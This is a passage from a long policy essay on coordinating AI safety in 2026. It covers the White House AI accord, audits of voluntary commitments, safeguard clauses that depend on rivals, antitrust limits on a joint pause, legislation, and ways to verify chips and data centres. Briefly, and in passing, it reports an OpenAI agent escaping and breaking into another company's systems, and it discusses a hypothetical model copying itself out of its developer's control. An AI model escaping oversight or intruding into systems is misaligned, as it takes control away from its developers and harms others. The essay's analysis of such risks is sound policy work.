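The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text is shorter than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). One of the signatories seems to have written it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Meta's chief executive proposed the accord at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but didn't sign, although both had signed in 2023.

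The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no date by which to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

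### How many promises the companies kept

The most thorough study of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. It turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Three of these covered the promise to protect model weights, asking whether the company had security practices for its weights, whether it had a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limited access to staff who needed it. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored 16 companies on every question. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. Vague wording, such as the undefined phrase "advance privacy", caused many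 of the disagreements.

The average score was 53 per cent, or 16 points out of 30. OpenAI came first with 25 points (83 per cent) and Apple last with four (13 per cent), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September 2023.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-made sound and images (92 per cent) and lowest on protecting model weights (17 per cent), where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Their second-lowest score, 34 per cent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

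The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for everyone else. The Forum writes its technical reports partly to help members keep such commitments, so rivals might have helped one another comply. But its members are also the richest companies and have the most dangerous models, and they would probably have scored well without the Forum.

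The best count for the Seoul commitments comes from METR, an AI testing nonprofit. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, it had found safety frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. xAI's was a draft, and the company did not publish a final version until that August. The other eight signatories, including Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu, had not published one. More than a year later Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

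Unlike the other two studies, the index grades how safely nine companies behave, regardless of what they promised. The fourth edition, from July 2026, uses 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell, gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, and the overall grade is an average. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from causing the largest catastrophes, such as human extinction.

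| Company | White House promises kept (to end of 2024) | Safety Index grade (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |
| Z.ai and Alibaba | Did not sign | D− |
| xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | Did not sign | F |
| Apple | 13% | Not graded |

The index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, isn't neutral. Tegmark chairs the institute, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Another is whether the company filled in the institute's questionnaire, which only five of the nine did. But Wang and colleagues used a quite different method and ranked the four companies that appear in both studies in nearly the same order, so the index probably measures more than agreement with its publisher.

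### What public documents leave out

Both studies rely mostly on what companies choose to publish, which can make a company look worse than it is. Of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that secures its model weights very well may have good reasons not to describe how, and the warnings that Frontier Model Forum members send each other are confidential. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero may mean only that nobody outside the company could find the evidence.

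Public documents can also make a company's record look better than it is. Meta earned its point for protecting children by partnering with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images because they didn't make any. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies also do this to advertise. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it must assume official reports are truthful.

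The companies can publicly account for roughly half of what they promised in the White House commitments, and neither kind of error changes that very much. The average falls from 53 to about 47 per cent without the four questions on labelling, and rises to about 57 per cent without the three on model weights, where secrecy is easiest to defend.

It is much harder to tell whether the promises changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023, and they suspect that the first seven signatories did better because their existing practices already suited the commitments. A company can score well this way without changing anything. The researchers therefore recommended that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they had changed because of their commitments, which nobody had asked the 2023 signatories to do.

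The 2026 accord raises the same difficulty. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that some of its measures were things the companies already did or had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had agreed to admit outside evaluators two weeks earlier. But the accord goes further for xAI. In June the Safety Index found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and xAI's parent company has now promised to have one by 31 December. A properly staffed team in January would be better evidence that a promise changed conduct than anything in the 2023 scores.

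Outsiders may have trouble finding out whether the companies comply, because the auditors report to each company's own board. Musk, who signed, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews advanced models, but the framework's terms are secret. In September, ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, joined other advocates in asking Trump to publish it (ARI 2026). Until he does, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept to it.

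### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which explains how it handles severe risks, to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger in the world had really changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also determine that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

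Anthropic already had a similar clause. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, allowed looser limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. From October 2024 the company could also lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to an existing danger. It promised to admit this openly and to press the US government to act.

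Version 3.0, in February 2026, went further by withdrawing Anthropic's promise to stop training unilaterally if its safety measures weren't ready. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan told Time that stopping while competitors went ahead would not have helped anyone. By that autumn Anthropic was arguably in the lead, so the first condition may well have held, but only Anthropic's leaders can decide whether the second does.

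According to the Safety Index, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and some of the four companies cited their competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel accused them of "moving the goalposts". In the Future of Life Institute's summary, Russell said companies now planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI's clause does not allow that much, since it bars the company from lowering its safeguards if it thinks this would meaningfully raise the overall risk. But OpenAI makes that judgement itself, just after a rival has gained an advantage.

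These clauses seem to conflict with the Seoul commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, and they made no exception for what others did. They would have had little need for a clause about rivals who break that promise if they had trusted one another to keep it.

Such a clause makes sense in a stag hunt. A company that promised to hold back regardless might have to choose between breaking its word and no longer being able to compete, so a conditional promise may be more honest. But the condition can easily fail. Suppose a company has five rivals, and each is 90 per cent likely to maintain comparable safeguards. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five do so is only 59 per cent, which is below the two-thirds confidence that restraint required in the earlier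 example. The least careful developer can therefore release all the others from their promises. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards in response to xAI, Anthropic could then cite OpenAI as a reason to lower its own.

The clauses also let a company do less when a rival does less, without obliging it to do more when a rival does more. To encourage restraint, a company could promise to match any safeguard its main competitors adopt, as OpenAI did informally when it followed Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators.

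According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in the first half of 2026, but neither offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

### Plans for a failure that involves everyone

Most safety frameworks tell a single company what to do before something goes wrong. If a model passes a certain test, the company adds protections or holds back the release. Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) that this leaves companies and governments unprepared to respond together when prevention fails. One example is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, which might be a nuisance or the start of a disaster. The developer, the cloud company hosting the model, rival developers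 with the same weakness and several governments might all need to act, and they would be discussing it for the first time during the crisis.

Mengesha thinks the gap comes from incentives rather than an oversight. A company that prepares for a joint response pays for staff and spare capacity, while the benefit goes to everyone. Saying exactly what it will do also leaves it less room to bargain with regulators and competitors. In experiments modelled on climate change, groups must together contribute enough money to avert a shared loss. Cooperation collapses when they don't know how much is enough, even though they all want it to succeed. AI developers don't know where the dangerous threshold is either, or what their competitors would do if they reached it.

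The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a list of possible emergencies, chosen by an independent panel. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan in a standard form, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps. For example, if a developer planned to ask a cloud company to shut down an escaped model within an hour, but the cloud company's plan required a court order first, they would discover the conflict before an emergency.

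Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it didn't act as promised. Mengesha borrows parts of the design from other fields, including the rules requiring countries to report dangerous disease outbreaks within a fixed time and the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard scale for nuclear accidents.

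Companies might accept a registry sooner than a limit on training, because they would only need to share information. Mengesha argues that openness about plans could improve coordination a good deal even without legal commitments. But the bonds and rewards depend on a government willing to impose them, and DeepSeek seems very unlikely to file its emergency plans with an American authority. Companies might also file impressive plans that they have never rehearsed.

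Parts of the idea have begun to appear in Washington. At its first meeting in October, Trump's AI task force told one of its vice-chairs, Emil Michael, to establish ways of reporting incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Those who receive the reports still need to agree in advance on what each of them will do in response.

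Mengesha also comments on Anthropic's rule about rivals. The rule is the sort of public statement the registry would collect, since it describes how one company would respond to another, but unfortunately that response is to do less.

### Promises and laws

Defenders of voluntary promises argue, with good evidence, that they lead to laws. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, as the Seoul signatories had promised to do sixteen months earlier. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The signatories of the 2026 accord wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, and two of those measures, internal controls and outside auditors, already appear in state and draft federal rules, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement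 be enforced?* (2026). A company that has paid for an auditor also has a reason to want its competitors to pay for one. Even the French lawyer Eric Barbry, who asked AFP who would punish companies that broke the accord, said such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside".

The opposing argument is that a promise gives politicians a reason to do nothing. On 21 September more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for compulsory testing of the most advanced models. The United States did not join them, and eight days later Trump presented the accord as proof that the companies were policing themselves. He called it "morally binding". Earlier that day he had promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, had helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation.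 Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard centre on the internet and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the danger.

The bills that followed the accord were stronger than those before it, which suggests that the accord did not take the pressure off Congress. In the first week of December, members of Congress put forward two proposals that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as the most comprehensive so far. Both proposals and a third would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The accord probably had little to do with the bills' strength, since the summer's hacking incidents and the November elections are likelier causes. The accord may still have delayed a law by giving the president, who would have to sign one, an argument against doing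 so.

The administration has also gone beyond promises. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to order the company to suspend the model on national security grounds. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the December proposals, would require approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

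The Safety Index allows a rough comparison of promises with laws. As American and European legal deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks. Over roughly the same period, all but xAI weakened their pledges to pause, which no law required them to keep. Laws seem to have been better than promises at getting companies to write safety frameworks, and perhaps at getting them to follow those frameworks, since California can fine a developer that breaks its own. But the developer still writes the framework, including any clause about what it may do if a rival is less careful.

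## Legal, commercial and political obstacles

A developer that doesn't want its safeguards to depend on its least careful rival could try to sign a contract with that rival, but its lawyers might advise against it.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means that courts condemn them without considering the justification. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and selling products.

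Safety is an unreliable defence in an antitrust case. A society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies could argue that most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have bought the product, and Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to them. But a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, so few general counsels would want to test this defence in court.

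The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the problem is solved. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk. If they all sign a contract to pause, the risk is high. If each company signs separately with an outside auditor, the risk is somewhere in between. Trust alone doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma, so the companies would need written commitments, notices, checks and penalties to make a pause trustworthy. Those same features would also help to prove in court that an agreement existed.

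European law is no easier. The EU treaty's ban on cartels mentions agreements that limit technical development, and fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Agreements that promote technical progress and share the benefit with consumers can be exempt, but companies must judge for themselves whether they qualify. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. An American waiver would therefore leave the same companies exposed in Europe. The EU's antitrust chief also seems unpersuaded that rivals should compete less, judging by the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

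### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders of four AI companies endorsed a slower pace, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four companies in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies made an illegal deal that will make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint traces the coordination to the statement that AI employees signed in July. The subscribers object to a private agreement as a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

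The companies' obvious defence is that they didn't coordinate, since the statements of 12 September set no limit, date or penalty. But making that argument would mean disputing some of the best recent evidence for the 2017 assumption. Even if the lawsuit fails, it also gives every executive a reason to say less in public about what rivals should do together.

Much safety cooperation is probably lawful already. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, and Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need one to begin work on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a practising lawyer, also finds more room for joint work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Legal uncertainty may still deter companies from cooperating. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, American developers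 aren't working together to stop foreign rivals from copying their models, though they all have a commercial interest in doing so.

### The search for an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said he was very suspicious of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion. By October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the administration had dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

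Critics outside the government agreed. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that Mistral and other European developers accused their American rivals of using safety to entrench their dominance.

U.S. senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in July 2026. The bill would let companies share information about severe AI risks and agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI. They would have to give the Justice Department written notice beforehand, but wouldn't need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than "an insubstantial part" of what they did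 served another purpose. The government could still seek a court order against a delay that was likely to increase the overall danger.

Companies would find that test of motive hard to pass. A leading AI company could lose the bill's protection if its motives for a joint delay were as mixed as DuPont's were over CFCs. The bill would also keep the companies' notices secret, so the public might not learn what they had agreed.

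In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether AI companies needed an antitrust exemption (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). The Chamber is a business lobby, but almost none of the experts wanted Congress to write an exemption. One cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. The agencies are also rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors for the first time since 2000. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked them to include safe harbours for AI safety.

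As of early December 2026, neither Congress nor the agencies are known to have granted any exemption. In principle this obstacle is easy to remove, but the people who could remove it distrust the companies asking them to. Agency guidance would take a few officials a few months, though it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. A statute requiring every developer to stop at a certain danger threshold would go further, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

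### What it costs to slow down alone

The Sherman Act does not stop a company from slowing down by itself, but its customers and investors may punish it. If 5 per cent of its remaining customers left each month for a rival's better model, it would lose 26 per cent of its original customers in six months. If every rival slowed down too, those customers would have no better model to switch to.

Investors matter even more to a company that loses money. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in November in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. It spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Investors who cover such losses are paying for models that don't exist yet. If they doubt those models, the company can't buy as much compute and falls further behind, and a temporary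 slowdown may become permanent.

According to ABC News, OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings in September when OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. The delay gave OpenAI more time without the pressure of publishing quarterly results, as listed companies must. OpenAI also put off a chance to raise a great deal of money, which is some evidence of commitment, but how much is unclear because a company with such losses could have had other reasons to wait. Its main competitor, Anthropic, did not follow. It made a securities filing in October, in which it reported that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the company's new code the month before (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). Amodei had just given AI's growing role in building its successors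 as a reason to slow down, but investors could see it as a reason to buy shares.

The legal duty to shareholders constrains both companies less than people often suppose. They are public benefit corporations, so their directors may weigh a public mission against profit, though shareholders who dislike the balance can still sell their shares.

Some restraint is possible despite commercial pressure. OpenAI stopped training its strongest models in September after an agent escaped. But such a stop has to be short unless competitors join in. Common rules would remove the advantage a company gains by continuing while others stop, although they wouldn't compensate investors who had expected faster growth. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested to the Associated Press that the industry could measure success as airlines do, by running on time and not crashing.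 Airlines have regulators who can ground a plane, so their example supports common rules more than leaving things to the market.

### Washington in the autumn of 2026

On 14 September 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). On 29 September he signed the voluntary accord with six companies. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

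These positions are more consistent than they seem. Trump has accepted voluntary promises, and his administration has used existing powers, as when it ordered Anthropic to suspend a model in June. He has resisted new rules that would bind both the companies and the president to a fixed procedure. With his approval, coordination can therefore reach the third step of the scale, voluntary commitment, but not the fifth.

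Industry-funded campaigning by groups such as Leading the Future is a second political obstacle. But according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterm elections, while groups that favoured safety rules did well.

The companies also lobby in private, where they can ask for weaker rules than their public statements suggest. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A month earlier, the company's chief executive had said publicly that the industry must slow down. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and by then slowing down might no longer help. Evaluators would need no licence, and the law would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it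 weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

At the other extreme, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the ban would criminalise existing AI. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That is close to the "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants, so people whose positions seem far apart may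 be able to reach a deal.

### What January 2027 can change

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January. Every bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, including the Schiff-Banks exemption and the Sanders-Casar ban. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, but with friendlier committee chairs deciding which bills get a hearing. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Without needing the president's signature, a committee could subpoena the secret terms on which the government reviews new models, or internal records that show whether any company really slowed down after September.

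Binding law is much less certain. Trump can veto a bill until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. The leaders of the antitrust agencies don't change with Congress, and neither do the courts, the subscribers' lawsuit or the investors' expectations. The voters' mandate is also unclear. Candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and Transformer judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A Congress that responds to those complaints could pass several AI laws without addressing the race to superintelligence.

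### A hundredfold in two years

Even if Congress were willing, AI could advance greatly during negotiations. METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a system completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. A two-year negotiation would span about 6.7 doublings, or a roughly hundredfold increase. If the trend held, public models that can now do tasks of up to 27 hours would reach about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work, by the end of the negotiation.

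The hundredfold figure describes tasks with checkable answers, at a success rate that few employers would accept from a person. It doesn't mean that AI would be a hundred times more intelligent or dangerous. The figure also depends on the estimated doubling time. In June, Felstead cited a METR estimate of roughly four months, which gives six doublings in two years, or a factor of 64. The trend isn't guaranteed to continue for that long.

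The EU's AI Act shows how AI development can outpace legislation. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original text had hardly considered. The law took effect in August 2024, and the power to fine the developers of those models was due to follow in August 2026. That was more than five years after the proposal, and treaties between rivals have often taken longer.

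Some government action is much faster. The US Commerce Department used an existing power to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, and the White House accord, which imposed no penalties, came 17 days after Amodei's essay. A legislature can therefore partly remove the mismatch by creating a regulator in advance and letting it adjust the limits as models change. A rule that every new model must pass a test before release also stays useful longer than one that sets a fixed amount of compute.

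### *The Closing Window*

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Closing Window* that government action on advanced AI may be less effective if it is delayed. Governments might one day decide that the technology is too dangerous and find that they can no longer restrain it.

A model is a file, and the best openly available ones, at about one terabyte, fit on a cheap disk. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. The argument is that governments therefore need to prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, which they can do only while training takes large numbers of chips in places they can find. Barnett describes fifteen ways they could lose that ability, such as chip smuggling, training spread over many small sites and the release of a dangerous model, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

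| What goes wrong | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track or control of chips | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Limits on training stop working | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Somebody builds or releases a dangerous model | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Politics prevents restraint | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Company influence and refusal to accept inspections are among the reversible political problems. All five of the nearly irreversible problems are technical. A government may therefore lose the technical means of restraint while it spends years overcoming its political obstacles.

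Because nobody can tell where the points of no return are, Barnett recommends low-cost preparations now that would not halt development. Governments would track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, fund ways to monitor how chips are used, require companies to report on AI capabilities, and exchange information with rivals.

The timing is one weak point in the argument, because estimates of how fast the compute requirement falls vary widely. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and governments can't find clusters of 100. A limit on training would fail once the requirement had fallen a thousandfold, which would take more than six years at the slowest rate Barnett cites (threefold a year) and about 20 months at the fastest (sixtyfold). Governments should prepare in either case, but only the fast rate makes the problem an emergency. The limit would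 probably also slow the decline, because researchers find many of these savings through large experiments, and Barnett would restrict some of the research too.

The paper's definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" model causes more trouble, because it includes models that can substantially help to build a directly harmful successor. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. If that counts as substantial help towards something harmful, the easiest form of restraint may no longer be possible. If it doesn't, the definition needs a threshold that Barnett admits nobody can yet measure. Losing control of one dangerous model wouldn't make it pointless to prevent a stronger one.

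The preparations may also have more drawbacks than they seem to. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steering these buyers towards renting computing power from large data centres. That would make chips easier to track, but it would also strengthen the biggest cloud companies, several of which build advanced AI themselves. Ferguson and Mistral already suspect that safety rules serve the incumbents, and this rule would favour them. Poorer countries, which used the Delhi summit to ask for more access to AI, would also have reason to object.

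### Whether fast progress creates the will to act

The opposing view is that rapid AI progress helps coordination, because visible advances alarm people who ignored arguments. Events in 2026 offer considerable support for this view. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) credited that summer's leaps in capability with bringing the idea of a slowdown to a "historic tipping point". Fortune (2026) reported widespread alarm after OpenAI's agent broke into another company's systems. The employees' statement, the chief executives' essays, the accord and the strongest bills so far all came within about five months. Harari complained in 2017 that AI played no part in election campaigns, but by 2026 candidates of both parties were campaigning on it.

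But the same progress makes winning look more valuable. Trump accepted guardrails on a condition about China, and the companies called for restraint while planning new models. Progress also makes people dependent on AI, which Barnett lists among the political problems that are difficult to reverse. More than a billion people now use AI, so a government that restricted it would be taking something away from voters.

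Governments can also make the most use of alarm when they have an agreement ready to sign. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union took eight months to agree even on a hotline, which was much simpler than a limit on AI training. A comparable shock over AI would create a similar chance for agreement, but a training limit would need chip records, monitoring tools and legal powers that governments have barely begun to prepare.

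## Whether an agreement could be checked

Chip records and monitoring tools matter because neither the United States nor China would trust the other's assurances. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that when an interviewer asked Vice-President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing advanced AI if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks. Those checks needn't be perfect, since a fair chance of catching a violation in time can be enough to make restraint the better choice.

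Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody would train a system with more than a certain amount of compute, and that existing systems could stay in use if they had passed a safety test. Inspectors would have to locate the chips and find out which buildings hold enough of them to matter. They would also need to know whether a large training run was under way in any of those buildings, and whether the systems serving customers were the ones that had passed. If researchers kept finding ways to do more with less compute, the governments might also have to restrict research and check that those restrictions were followed.

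Even flawless checks would show only that both sides were obeying the rule, not that the rule addresses the danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this limitation. It applies to a limit on compute as much as to one on perplexity.

### Finding the chips

New chips are much easier to track than chips already sold. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Nobody has yet built a registry of serial numbers, owners and locations, but one would reveal chips that went missing on the way. It would also show how much compute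 each company buys, though not what the company does with it.

About 20 million advanced AI chips already exist. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but roughly a million would still be unaccounted for.

A registry also needs a way to confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies using a key that only it holds, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. The check reveals only the chip's rough location.

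*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers at most $12.5 million a year. Engineers have tested a rudimentary version of the method on Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own version. The method doesn't work on chips in a crate or a warehouse, and a capable adversary could interfere with the timing.

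A cruder check would be to pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to the nearest American embassy. Avellar and Grunewald designed both checks for American export controls, which Washington can impose on buyers as a condition of sale. China would have to agree to similar checks on chips that Huawei makes.

### Inspecting data centres, and spotting hidden ones

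Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips, compare serial numbers with the records and check that the machines work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use but labour-intensive, and says the most rigorous audits, designed to catch active deception, aren't feasible yet. Inspection is also the most intrusive of the location checks, because it brings foreigners into buildings that hold trade secrets and perhaps military work. Inspection can also fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme that used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Video inspection is cheaper and less intrusive, but AI can now fake live video.

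Inspectors also have to know where to go. The International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared sites in the 1980s and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Satellite imagery is the main way to find undeclared data centres. It needs no permission, but it shows only the outside of a building. How well it works depends on the size of the data centre, which researchers measure in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match its computing power.

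| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite image shows |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for an ordinary building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
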